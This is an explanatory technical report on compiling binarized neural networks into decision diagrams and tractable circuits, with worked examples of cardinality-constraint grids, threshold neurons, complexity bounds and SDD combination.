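# Compiling binarized neural networks into decision diagrams and tractable logical circuits

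## What is a binarized network, and what does compiling it mean?

A binarized neural network, or BNN, is a neural network whose weights and activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) take only two values, +1 and −1. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for training such networks so that image classifiers could run on small, low-power devices. Each weight takes one bit to store, and bitwise operations replace most of the multiplications. Accuracy fell only slightly on easy tasks. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, the paper's two implementations misclassified 0.96% and 1.40% of the test images, compared with 0.94% for the unbinarized network used as a baseline.

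If its inputs are also binary, a BNN that sorts inputs into two classes computes a Boolean function, which maps a list of bits to a single bit. Compiling the network means rewriting this function, without changing its value on any input, in a form that lets us answer chosen hard questions in time polynomial in the size of that form. For an image classifier, typical questions are whether any image within five pixel flips of a given one receives a different label, how many such images there are, and which pixels suffice to fix the label. Compilation can be very slow and its result very large, but it is done only once, and the result can be reused for every later question.

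### From layers to a Boolean function

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, describe a BNN as a chain of blocks. An internal block takes a vector x of +1s and −1s and sends it through three layers:

- The linear layer computes y = ⟨a, x⟩ + b for each neuron: the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1, plus a real-valued bias b.
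- Batch normalization rescales that number to z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ, where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation from training and α and γ are learned constants.
- The sign layer outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

The output block has a linear layer that scores each class and an argmax layer that picks the class with the highest score. The argmax layer needs a rule for ties, since otherwise the network would not define a function. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) picks the tied class that comes first in the list.

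Every block therefore uses real numbers internally but does not output them. For example, Narodytska and colleagues consider a neuron with two inputs, weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, and the corresponding values of z are −0.044, 0.076 and 0.196. So the neuron outputs −1 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1. If we write 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, the neuron computes "x₁ or not x₂". Together, the real parameters only set how large the weighted sum must be (or, when α is negative, how small) for the neuron to output +1.

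Each neuron maps bits to a single bit, so a block of neurons, or a chain of blocks, maps bits to bits. A network with ten classes gives ten Boolean functions, one per class, of which exactly one is true on any given input. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) defines a classifier this way, as a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive "class formulas", regardless of how they were produced. With two classes, a single function is enough because the other is its negation. *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019) calls the function from features to class the decision function. It gives the predicted class but not the scores.

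The inputs must be binary, but pixels usually come as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Courbariaux and colleagues feed in each number as eight separate bits, which keeps the function Boolean. But each pixel then needs eight variables, and the first layer has to weight the most significant bit 128 times as heavily as the least significant one. Most of the compilation work on digits instead starts from black-and-white images, with one variable per pixel.

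The same literature also uses a confusingly similar name, "binary neural networks," for a different kind of network. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020), these networks have 0/1 inputs and outputs at every neuron, but their weights are real numbers. This report calls them step-activation networks, after the step function that turns each weighted sum into a 0 or a 1. One neuron in that paper fires when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52. Checking all eight cases shows that this neuron computes the same function as A + B − C ≥ 1.

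A neuron whose weights differ in magnitude can compute Boolean functions that no BNN neuron with the same inputs can. For example, a neuron with weights 2, 1 and 1 and threshold 2 fires when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1, which happens on five of the eight inputs. The weights of a BNN neuron all have the same magnitude, so with three inputs it can only test whether at least k of three literals are true (a literal is a variable or its negation). This condition, called a cardinality constraint, holds on 8, 7, 4, 1 or 0 of the eight inputs. Both kinds of network compute Boolean functions and can be compiled, but a BNN neuron is simpler, which affects how large its diagram can get.

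### A running example

The running example is a small network with four binary inputs, x₁ to x₄, and two hidden neurons whose weights are all +1. The first hidden neuron, h₁, fires when at least two inputs are 1. The second, h₂, fires when at least three are. The network outputs 1 when h₁ fires and h₂ does not, that is, when exactly two inputs are 1.

In ±1 arithmetic this is an ordinary BNN. An input with k ones has the sum k − (4 − k) = 2k − 4. Neuron h₁ has a bias of 0 and fires when k ≥ 2, while h₂ has a bias of −1 and fires when k ≥ 3. The output neuron has weights +1 and −1 and a bias of −1. Its sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when only h₁ fires, and −1 when both hidden neurons fire or neither does.

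This network has sixteen possible inputs, so anyone can check a claim about it by testing each one. A network whose input is an image of 784 black-and-white pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, which is too many to test.

### Satisfiability and counting

Many questions about a network reduce to two standard problems. Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a Boolean function is true on at least one input. Model counting (#SAT) is the problem of counting the inputs on which it is true, and that number is the function's model count. For example, a network has an adversarial example near an image exactly when the formula "this input is near the image, and the network labels it differently" is satisfiable, and the number of such examples is the formula's model count.

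Counting is the harder of the two, and complexity theory describes the gap with the classes NP and PP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if it comes down to whether at least one of a possibly exponential number of candidates passes a quick check, and in PP if it comes down to whether more than half of them do. Every problem in NP is also in PP. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) uses SAT as the model problem for NP and MajSat, the problem of deciding whether a function is true on the majority of its inputs, as the one for PP. For the running example, the answer to SAT is yes, the model count is 6, and the answer to MajSat is no, since 6 is less than half of 16.

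Since SAT and MajSat are complete for their classes, a fast method that solved either one for every formula would also solve every other problem in its class fast. Compilation moves this difficulty into the rewriting step, where the result may be exponentially larger than the network. Shih presents the choice as a trade-off. At one extreme, one keeps the network as it is, which takes no work in advance, but every question about it may be hard to answer. One can also translate the network into conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of ORs of literals, and give that to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a satisfying input. The translation takes little computation, but the solver starts a new search for each question. A third option is to compile the network into a decision diagram, which means doing the hard computation before asking any questions.

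### The example as a decision diagram

An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, is a graph with one starting node, the root, and two leaves, 0 and 1. Every node except the leaves tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for each value of that variable. Evaluating an input means starting at the root and following the edges that match the input's values until reaching a leaf, which gives the output. All paths test the variables in the same order, though a path may skip some. The diagram is reduced if it contains no two identical sub-diagrams and no node whose two edges lead to the same node. Randal Bryant showed in the 1980s that each Boolean function has exactly one reduced OBDD for a given variable order, so two networks with the same decision function compile to the same reduced diagram under that order, even if their weights differ.

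In the running example, the diagram tests the inputs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄. Only the number of 1s among the inputs read so far matters, so each level has one node for each count that leaves the answer open. The root, A, tests x₁. At the second level, B0 and B1 test x₂ after zero 1s and one 1, respectively. At the third level, C0, C1 and C2 test x₃ after zero, one and two 1s.

The fourth level has only two nodes. If none or all of the first three inputs are 1, the network rejects whatever x₄ is, so both cases go straight to leaf 0. D1 is reached when exactly one of the three is 1 and accepts if x₄ is 1, while D2 is reached when exactly two are 1 and accepts if x₄ is 0. The diagram therefore has eight decision nodes, with 1, 2, 3 and 2 on its four levels.

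| Node | Tests | Ones so far | Edge for 0 | Edge for 1 | Accepted completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | 0 | B0 | B1 | 6 |
| B0 | x₂ | 0 | C0 | C1 | 3 |
| B1 | x₂ | 1 | C1 | C2 | 3 |
| C0 | x₃ | 0 | leaf 0 | D1 | 1 |
| C1 | x₃ | 1 | D1 | D2 | 2 |
| C2 | x₃ | 2 | D2 | leaf 0 | 1 |
| D1 | x₄ | 1 | leaf 0 | leaf 1 | 1 |
| D2 | x₄ | 2 | leaf 1 | leaf 0 | 1 |

The last column is the model count, computed from the bottom up. D1 and D2 each have one accepted value of x₄. The count for each node above them is the sum of its two children's counts, with 0 for leaf 0. So C1 has 1 + 1 = 2, B0 has 1 + 2 = 3, and the root has 3 + 3 = 6. This takes eight additions, one per node, instead of sixteen evaluations of the network. The saving is trivial here, but it matters when the number of inputs grows and the number of nodes does not explode with it.

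In general, the count has to double for each variable that an edge skips. In a diagram for h₁ alone, for example, h₁ is 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so an edge leads from the second level directly to leaf 1. That edge stands for four inputs, one for each setting of x₃ and x₄. In the running example, the only edges that skip a variable go to leaf 0, where the count is 0 and doubling doesn't change it.

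### Which property makes which question cheap

An OBDD is a special case of a circuit in negation normal form (NNF), which consists of AND gates and OR gates, with negation allowed only directly on the variables. An OBDD node that tests x, with sub-diagram α on its 0-edge and β on its 1-edge, is the circuit (¬x ∧ α) ∨ (x ∧ β). Node C1 above becomes (¬x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₃ ∧ ¬x₄). In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) worked out which properties of NNF circuits make which questions tractable. Being in NNF does not by itself make a circuit more tractable, since any Boolean circuit can be put into that form while at most doubling its size.

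Satisfiability is quick to check when a circuit is decomposable, meaning that the sub-circuits feeding each AND gate share no variables. A circuit with this property is a DNNF. For example, "h₁ fires" can be written as an OR over the six pairs of inputs, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ … ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄), where each AND joins two different variables. We can check whether a DNNF is satisfiable by working upwards from the literals. An OR gate is satisfiable if one of its inputs is. An AND gate is satisfiable if all of its inputs are, because solutions on separate variables never conflict.

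Without decomposability, that last step fails. In the circuit "h₂ fires and h₁ does not", the two halves share all four variables. Some inputs make h₂ fire and others keep h₁ from firing, so each half is satisfiable. But no input satisfies both, because h₂ needs at least three ones to fire and h₁ needs only two. For the same reason, connecting the compiled neurons as the network does is not enough to compile the network.

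Decomposability is not enough for counting. In the six-term OR, each pair is true on 4 of the 16 inputs, which adds up to 24, but only 11 inputs make the OR true. An input with three ones satisfies three of the pairs, so it is counted three times, and the input with four ones is counted six times. Determinism prevents this by requiring that at most one input of an OR gate be true at a time. A circuit with both properties is a d-DNNF, and we can count its satisfying inputs by multiplying at the AND gates and adding at the OR gates. The circuit for C1 is a d-DNNF because one of its two terms requires x₃ to be true and the other requires it to be false. Setting each literal to 1 gives 1·1 + 1·1 = 2, as in the table.

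The arithmetic also requires smoothness, which means that all the inputs of an OR gate mention the same variables. For example, x₁ ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂) is decomposable and deterministic and is true on three of its four inputs, but multiplying and adding gives 1 + 1 = 2 because the first term leaves out x₂. Replacing that term with x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₂) gives 2 + 1 = 3. The new factor counts both values of x₂, which is the same correction as the doubling rule for skipped variables. Smoothing a circuit takes at most quadratic time (Darwiche, 2022, *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*), and counting on a smooth d-DNNF then takes time linear in its number of edges.

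Darwiche and Marquis found that determinism without decomposability makes none of the questions they studied tractable. Decomposability makes satisfiability tractable, and adding determinism makes counting tractable too. The fixed variable order of OBDDs also allows a fast test of whether two diagrams represent the same function; no such test was known for d-DNNFs when they wrote. For some functions, the smallest d-DNNF is exponentially larger than the smallest DNNF, and for some, the smallest OBDD is exponentially larger than the smallest d-DNNF. Darwiche and Marquis advised listing the operations an application needs and then choosing the most compact form that supports them.

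The sentential decision diagram, or SDD, lies between the d-DNNF and the OBDD. An OBDD node branches on one variable and so has two branches. An SDD node splits its variables into two groups and branches on formulas over the first group, called primes, exactly one of which is true on any input. Each prime comes with a formula over the second group, called its sub, which says what remains to be satisfied. Split the inputs of the running example into {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, and the top node has three branches:

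- neither x₁ nor x₂ is 1, and both x₃ and x₄ are;
- exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and exactly one of x₃ and x₄ is;
- both x₁ and x₂ are 1, and neither x₃ nor x₄ is.

The count is 1·1 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 6 again. A binary tree with the variables at its leaves, called a vtree, determines how the groups split at each level. If the tree splits off one variable at a time, the SDD is an OBDD in different notation. Other trees can give diagrams exponentially smaller than any OBDD. SDDs still allow fast conjunction, disjunction and negation, which are the operations needed to assemble a network from its neurons.

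### How neural networks came to be compiled

This theory was developed without neural networks in mind. When Darwiche and Marquis published their map of more than a dozen forms in 2002, people usually compiled logical knowledge, such as the description of a device to be diagnosed. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Chan and Darwiche (2003) extended compilation to classifiers with an algorithm that turns a naive Bayes classifier into an ordered decision diagram. Naive Bayes is a simple probabilistic method that treats the features as independent once the class is known.

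Chan and Darwiche's example is a classifier that reads three pregnancy tests and answers yes when the probability of pregnancy is at least 0.9. The prior probability of pregnancy in the model is 0.87, but they calculated that it could be anywhere from 0.684 to just under 0.970 without changing the decision for any of the eight combinations of test results. The diagram represents only the decision function, so it would stay the same even though the probabilities changed. They wanted to use such diagrams to tell whether two classifiers ever disagree, and on how many cases. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) used them to explain individual decisions.

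A naive Bayes classifier and a neuron with a step activation both add up one weight per feature and compare the total with a threshold. The 2003 algorithm for naive Bayes classifiers therefore applies unchanged to such a neuron, as Shi and colleagues observe, but no one made use of this for a long time.

The other line of work that led to compilation used SAT solving. In a 2018 AAAI paper, Narodytska and colleagues translated an entire BNN into a CNF formula without approximation. Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues independently found a different encoding. On a network with five fully connected layers, Narodytska and colleagues used their encoding to either find an adversarial perturbation or prove that none existed for up to 95% of the digit images they tried. They could answer only one question at a time this way, each about whether something existed, such as an adversarial perturbation.

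The two lines of research met in 2019. In March, Choi, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits*, compiled step-activation networks neuron by neuron with the algorithm from 2003, which limited them to neurons with dozens of inputs. In July, Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, built the diagram of a BNN by querying the network largely as a black box. According to Zhang and colleagues, that method could handle only toy networks, such as one with 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. In 2020, Shi and colleagues reached neurons with hundreds of inputs by giving the weights fixed precision. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built diagrams directly from the cardinality constraints of BNNs with 784 inputs and up to 200 hidden neurons, though only for the inputs in a chosen region.

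## How does one neuron become a decision diagram?

The real-valued parameters of a BNN neuron affect its output only by setting the minimum number of inputs that must agree with their weights for the neuron to output +1. Once we know that number, the neuron's decision diagram is easy to build and always small. Neurons whose weights differ in magnitude are harder to compile, and some have no small diagram.

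### Folding batch normalization into a threshold

Take a neuron with n inputs. For each input xᵢ, let the literal ℓᵢ be xᵢ if the weight is +1 and ¬xᵢ if it is −1. A true literal adds 1 to the weighted sum and a false one subtracts 1, so if t literals are true, the sum is t − (n − t) = 2t − n. With the bias and batch normalization, the neuron fires when

α(2t − n + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

The standard deviation σ is positive. If the scale α is positive too, we can multiply both sides by σ/α and solve for t:

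t ≥ (n + μ − b − γσ/α)/2.

Since t is a whole number, we can round the right-hand side up to an integer k. The neuron then computes the cardinality constraint "at least k of ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are true", which is the form Zhang and colleagues use for every neuron.

The running example has no batch normalization, which amounts to setting α = σ = 1 and μ = γ = 0. For h₁, n = 4 and b = 0, so k = 4/2 = 2. For h₂, b = −1, so 5/2 rounds up to k = 3. The output neuron has the literals h₁ and ¬h₂ and a bias of −1, so its threshold is 3/2 rounded up to 2, and both literals must be true. The formula also works for the two-input neuron with batch normalization from the previous section. Its right-hand side is about 0.37, which rounds up to 1, so at least one of x₁ and ¬x₂ must be true. This matches the function we found by trying all the cases.

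If α is negative, multiplying by σ/α reverses the inequality, and the neuron fires when the number of false literals is at least (n − μ + b + γσ/α)/2, again rounded up. For example, changing α from 0.12 to −0.12 in the two-input neuron gives a threshold of about −0.03, which rounds up to 0. No literals have to be false, so the neuron fires on every input. If α is 0, the inputs have no effect and the sign of γ decides the output.

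A threshold of 0 or less makes a neuron constantly 1, and a threshold above n makes it constantly 0. So with the signs of the weights fixed and α positive, the four remaining real parameters and the bias can produce only n + 2 functions, one for each threshold k from 0 to n + 1.

The output layer has no sign function, but comparing two of its classes also gives a cardinality constraint. If both classes have the same weight for a hidden neuron, that neuron cancels out of the difference between their scores. Suppose classes A and B have opposite weights for m hidden neurons, and t of those neurons raise A's score. Then A scores at least as high as B when t ≥ m/2 + (b′ − b)/4, where b is A's bias and b′ is B's. If the right-hand side is a whole number, the scores can tie, and the threshold must increase by one if B comes before A in the list. A class wins if it beats every other class, so a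 network with ten classes needs nine constraints per class, or 90 in all.

### The diagram of a cardinality constraint

We can decide whether at least k of n literals are true by reading them one by one and counting the true and false ones so far. Zhang and colleagues lay out the diagram as a grid in which each node stands for one pair of counts. A true literal leads one row down, and a false one leads one column to the right. Once k literals are true, the answer is 1 whatever the rest are. Once n − k + 1 are false, at most k − 1 can be true, so the answer is 0.

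For h₁, where n = 4 and k = 2, the grid has two rows and three columns. Each cell gives the variable that the node tests:

| | No zeros so far | One zero so far | Two zeros so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ones so far | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| One 1 so far | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |

A 1 in the bottom row leads to leaf 1, and a 0 in the last column leads to leaf 0. For example, a path reaches the top right node after two zeros, so it ends at leaf 1 only if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. If a weight is −1, the literal is the negated variable, and the node's two edges swap.

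The grid has k rows and n − k + 1 columns. The algorithm fills it in from the bottom right corner, so both children of a node exist before the node does, and each node takes one step. Zhang and colleagues bound both the number of nodes and the running time by O((n − k)·k). The exact number of nodes is k(n − k + 1), which is six for both h₁ and h₂. Reduction can't shrink the grid, because two nodes that test the same variable require different numbers of true literals from those that remain. Changing the variable order doesn't help either, because a count is the same in any order.

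The grid is largest when k is about half of n. The diagram for a neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a black-and-white MNIST image then has 392 × 393 = 154,056 nodes and takes up a few megabytes. This is unusually small for a Boolean function. *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026) recalls that, by a counting argument, almost all Boolean functions need OBDDs of size exponential in the number of variables.

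### Neurons with real-valued weights

When weights differ in magnitude, as they do in step-activation networks, counting literals is no longer enough. The diagram must track the weighted sum so far, which can take up to 2ⁱ values after i inputs. Chan and Darwiche keep the diagram smaller by merging partial inputs that have different sums but leave the same function of the remaining inputs.

The neuron of Shi and colleagues that fires when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52 shows how this works. Suppose we have read A and B, and only C is left:

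| A, B | Sum so far | What remains | Sums that leave the same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | always 0 | below 0.52 |
| 0, 1 | 0.95 | ¬C | from 0.52 to just under 1.57 |
| 1, 0 | 1.15 | ¬C | from 0.52 to just under 1.57 |
| 1, 1 | 2.10 | always 1 | 1.57 or more |

With a sum of either 0.95 or 1.15, the neuron fires exactly when C is 0, because both sums fall within the range shown in the last column. The sum must be at least 0.52 for the neuron to fire when C is 0, and below 0.52 + 1.05 = 1.57 for it not to fire when C is 1. Chan and Darwiche call such a range an equivalence interval.

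The algorithm builds the diagram recursively and keeps a list of finished nodes and their intervals for each level. When it reaches a level, it checks whether the current partial sum falls into an interval on that level's list. If so, it reuses that interval's node. Otherwise it creates a new node, building the node's children first. To compute the new node's interval, it shifts each child's interval back by the weight on the edge leading to that child, then takes the overlap. This computation starts from the leaves, where all sums of at least 0.52 belong to leaf 1 and all lower sums to leaf 0.

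Removing the nodes whose two edges lead to the same place leaves four decision nodes: one for A, two for B and one for C. When A is 0, B = 0 leads to leaf 0 and B = 1 to the C node. When A is 1, B = 0 leads to the C node and B = 1 to leaf 1. The C node accepts if C is 0. This is also the two-by-two grid for "at least two of A, B and ¬C". The interval at the root shows that the starting sum of 0 could be anywhere from −0.43 to just under 0.42 without changing the function. Equivalently, the threshold could be anything above 0.10 and up to 0.95.

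After the algorithm has processed i of n inputs, there are at most 2ⁱ partial inputs, so a level near the top of the diagram has at most that many nodes. Near the bottom, the number of nodes is limited by the 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ settings of the remaining n − i inputs. As the starting sum rises, the remaining function changes only when one of these settings crosses the threshold, so it can take at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1 forms. The two limits are about equal halfway down, so the algorithm creates at most O(2^(n/2)) nodes in total and runs in O(n·2^(n/2)) time. For 50 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about 34 million, while the number of possible inputs is about 10¹⁵. Chan and Darwiche put the practical limit at about 50 features, though they expected to handle more in favorable cases.

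In their experiments, diagrams for naive Bayes classifiers with random parameters came close to this bound. With 20 binary features and the best of the orders they tried, the average diagram had 1,531 nodes, about half the bound. With 30 features it had 50,100, about 33 times as many, which is close to the factor of 2⁵ = 32 that the bound predicts. Classifiers trained on real data had diagrams much smaller than the bound. The diagram for a classifier that tells edible from poisonous mushrooms by 22 features, many with more than two values, had 43,638 nodes, compared with a bound of about 10⁸. Chan and Darwiche explain that many of the classifier's probabilities were 0 or 1, which leaves fewer distinct cases.

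A much better guarantee is unlikely. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* proves that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into an ordered decision diagram is NP-hard, and the same is true of neurons with arbitrary weights. The difficulty comes from subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to exactly K. Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2014), in *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, point out that the conditions "the weighted sum is at most K" and "the weighted sum is at most K − 1" are the same Boolean function exactly when no subset adds up to K. Since a function has only one reduced OBDD for a given variable order, anyone who could compile both conditions quickly could solve subset sum by comparing the two diagrams.

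### Integer weights and rounding

Compiling a neuron, like solving subset sum, is hard only when the numbers are large. Suppose the weights and threshold are integers, and let W be the sum of their absolute values. After any number of inputs, the partial sum is an integer between −W and W, so it has at most 2W + 1 possible values. Shi and colleagues build a table with one row per input and one column per possible remaining threshold. Each cell becomes a node whose two edges lead to cells in the next row. The diagram therefore has O(nW) nodes and takes O(nW) time to build, a result they note was already known. For weights of +1 and −1 and a threshold no larger than n, W is at most 2n, so the bound is quadratic, like that of the grid.

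Multiplying real-valued weights by a power of ten and dropping the remaining decimals turns them into integers. Multiplying the example neuron's parameters by 100 gives 115·A + 95·B − 105·C ≥ 52. W is then 367 and nW is 1,101, although the reduced diagram still has only four nodes. Keeping one decimal instead gives 11·A + 9·B − 10·C ≥ 5, which computes the same function and lowers nW to 105. Keeping no decimals gives A − C ≥ 0, which changes the function, because the neuron now also fires when all three inputs are 0 and when only A and C are 1.

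Shi and colleagues tested how much precision a neuron needs in practice. They trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 16 × 16 black-and-white images from the USPS dataset, starting from ten different random seeds. Then they varied the number of digits they kept:

| Digits of precision | Result, over ten seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 97.8% average test accuracy |
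| 2 | 98.6% average test accuracy |
| 5 | memory ran out in all ten runs |

The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, as the O(nW) bound would suggest, since each extra digit makes W about ten times larger. The results were similar when Shi and colleagues averaged over all 45 pairs of digit classes. For comparison, the exact algorithm's worst case for 256 inputs is on the order of 2¹²⁸ nodes.

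A single neuron can therefore classify these images well with only one or two digits of precision. But the diagram is exact only for the rounded neuron. Two neurons with the same test accuracy may misclassify different images, and they may also differ on images outside the test set, such as those a few pixel flips away from a given image. A robustness guarantee computed from the diagram may therefore not hold for the original neuron. The simplest remedy is to use the rounded neuron as the classifier. Rounding is unnecessary when neurons have few inputs. In the same paper, Shi and colleagues used the exact algorithm for their convolutional networks, whose first-layer neurons each take a 3 × 3 patch of the image as input.

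Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, also give up exactness, but they bound the error. For a neuron with d-bit integer weights and any error rate ε, they construct an OBDD of size polynomial in n, d and 1/ε that disagrees with the neuron on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This fraction can be measured under the uniform distribution or any other distribution that a small diagram can generate. The construction also covers some more complex classifiers.

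The construction starts from the diagram of partial sums, which may be too large to write down. On each level, a node with a higher sum accepts at least as many completions as one with a lower sum. Chubarian and Turán work upwards from the leaves, keeping a new node only when its probability of acceptance is higher by a small factor than that of the last node they kept. They find these nodes by binary search, without listing the others, and redirect each edge to the nearest kept node with an equal or higher sum. Redirecting an edge never lowers the sum, so the finished diagram accepts every input the neuron accepts and a few more.

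They argue that a small additional error is acceptable because a learned classifier is only approximately right anyway. This is reasonable for questions about the whole input space, such as what share of inputs the neuron accepts, but less convincing for questions about one image. About nine billion 256-pixel images lie within five pixel flips of any given one, but they make up less than one part in 10⁶⁷ of all possible inputs. An approximate diagram with an error rate of one in a million under the uniform distribution could therefore be wrong about every one of them.

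### Neurons with no small diagram

NP-hardness concerns the time it takes to find the diagram, so a small diagram could still always exist. Large weights do not prove otherwise. Abío and colleagues give the example of 30001·x₁ + 19999·x₂ + 39998·x₃ ≤ 50007, which is the same function as 3·x₁ + 2·x₂ + 4·x₃ ≤ 5 and has a diagram with three decision nodes.

Some neurons do need exponentially large diagrams. *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, 1994) proved this first for a fixed variable order. Its example neuron has the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n/2 − 1), each of them twice, and its threshold is half of the total. If the diagram reads one copy of every weight before any of the second copies, there are 2^(n/2) possible sums at the halfway point. For each sum, some setting of the remaining inputs reaches the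 threshold exactly. The same setting leaves any smaller sum short, so no two sums can share a node. This matches the upper bound. But if the diagram reads the two copies of each weight one after the other, its width (the largest number of nodes on any level) is constant.

Another neuron has a large diagram whatever the order of its inputs. Hosaka and colleagues arrange n = m² inputs in a square, with m even, and give each input a weight with exactly two 1s in binary, one marking its row and the other its column. The threshold is again half of the total. Under any order, the diagram at some point has read inputs from half of the rows or half of the columns. By then at least 2^(m/2) different sums are possible, each of which can still reach the threshold exactly, so the width is at least 2^(√n/2). Abío and colleagues later gave a clearer proof, because researchers who work on such constraints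 had overlooked the result and considered the question open.

This bound grows slowly, guaranteeing a width of only 2⁸ = 256 for 256 inputs and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 for 784 inputs. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima's *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions* raised the lower bound on size to the order of n·2^(c·n^(1−ε)), whose exponent is nearly linear in n, as in the upper bound. It also showed that the ranking of the weights by size is not enough on its own to choose a good variable order. Chan and Darwiche had some success with sorting by weight, but the order made little difference for their classifiers, where the worst diagram was at most about twice as large as the best.

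Abío and colleagues prove that unequal weights also give a diagram of polynomial size if every weight is a power of two and the diagram reads the inputs with the smallest weights first. Any integer weight is a sum of powers of two, so they can split an input with weight 9 into two copies with weights 8 and 1. This works well for translating constraints into CNF for a SAT solver, which is their purpose, because they can add clauses that force the copies to be equal. It doesn't help with counting, because the polynomial diagram treats the copies as separate variables and its model count includes settings in which they disagree.

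BNN neurons avoid all of these difficulties because the grid is exact and its size is at most quadratic in the number of inputs, whatever the variable order. Even 200 neurons that each read 784 pixels need at most about 31 million nodes in total if we store their diagrams separately. If the diagram of a whole BNN becomes unmanageably large, the cause must be how the neurons combine.

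## How are the neurons combined into one diagram for the whole network?

A neuron in the second layer takes the outputs of other neurons as input. We can build its diagram as before, but the nodes then test hidden neurons instead of pixels. To get a diagram over the pixels, we substitute the hidden neurons' own diagrams into it. Choi et al. and Shi et al. do this with a bottom-up method. Another method is to encode the whole network as a CNF formula and compile it with a general-purpose compiler. With both methods, the result agrees with the network on every possible input.

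### The bottom-up route

The method first compiles each neuron into an OBDD over its own inputs, which are features or other neurons. It then turns the OBDDs into circuits and wires them together as in the network. Each OBDD node that tests a variable becomes an OR gate, two AND gates and a NOT gate. In the running example, the OBDDs for h₁ and h₂ have six such nodes each and the output neuron's has two, so the wired circuit has 14 × 4 = 56 gates before any simplification.

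The wired circuit computes the network's decision function, and its size is proportional to the total size of the neurons' diagrams. But it is not decomposable, because the hidden neurons share inputs. Even checking whether a wired circuit is satisfiable is NP-complete for step-activation networks, because any CNF formula can be written as such a network. The network has one hidden neuron per clause, with weight 0 for variables missing from the clause, and an output neuron that fires when all the hidden neurons do. *KLay* (2024) notes that converting a general NNF circuit into a d-DNNF is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as model counting.

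In the third step, we choose one vtree for all the input features and go through the wired circuit from the inputs upward, replacing each gate with an SDD. A literal is already an SDD. Once we have SDDs for a gate's inputs, the Apply operation combines them into an SDD for the gate. NOT gates are easier because negating an SDD only requires negating its subs. The SDD for the last gate represents the whole network. This kind of bottom-up compilation is still in use. For example, *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) builds on it and likewise requires the circuits to split their shared variables in the same way.

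*On the Role of Canonicity in Bottom-up Knowledge Compilation* (Van den Broeck and Darwiche, 2014) describes how Apply works. To conjoin two SDD nodes that split the variables into the same two groups, Apply pairs every branch of one with every branch of the other. For each pair, it conjoins the two primes. If the primes contradict each other, it drops the pair. Otherwise it conjoins the two subs in the same way, and the conjoined prime and sub become a branch of the new node. Finally, it merges any branches that have the same sub.

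In the running example, we can split the inputs into {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. The SDDs for h₁ and for "not h₂" then both have three branches with the same primes:

| Prime | Sub for h₁ | Sub for "not h₂" | Conjunction of the subs |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither x₁ nor x₂ is 1 | both x₃ and x₄ are 1 | always true | both x₃ and x₄ are 1 |
| exactly one of them is 1 | at least one is 1 | at most one is 1 | exactly one is 1 |
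| both are 1 | always true | neither is 1 | neither is 1 |

Apply checks nine pairs of branches. Six of them combine different primes, which contradict each other, so only the three pairs shown in the table's rows remain. The table's first and last columns together form the network's SDD from the first section.

Merging matters more for "h₂ fires and h₁ does not", which no input satisfies. Here too, three pairs have consistent primes, but all three subs are false. Apply merges them into a single branch whose prime is always true and whose sub is false. The SDD then shrinks to the constant 0, which exposes the contradiction that was hidden in the wired circuit.

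### Why cheap steps can have an exponential result

The size of an SDD is the total number of branches of its nodes. If Apply skips the merging, conjoining SDDs of sizes s and t takes O(s·t) time and produces an SDD of size O(s·t). The size bound is loose in the running example, where the SDDs for h₁ and "not h₂" both have size 13 and their conjunction has size 15, compared with 13 × 13 = 169.

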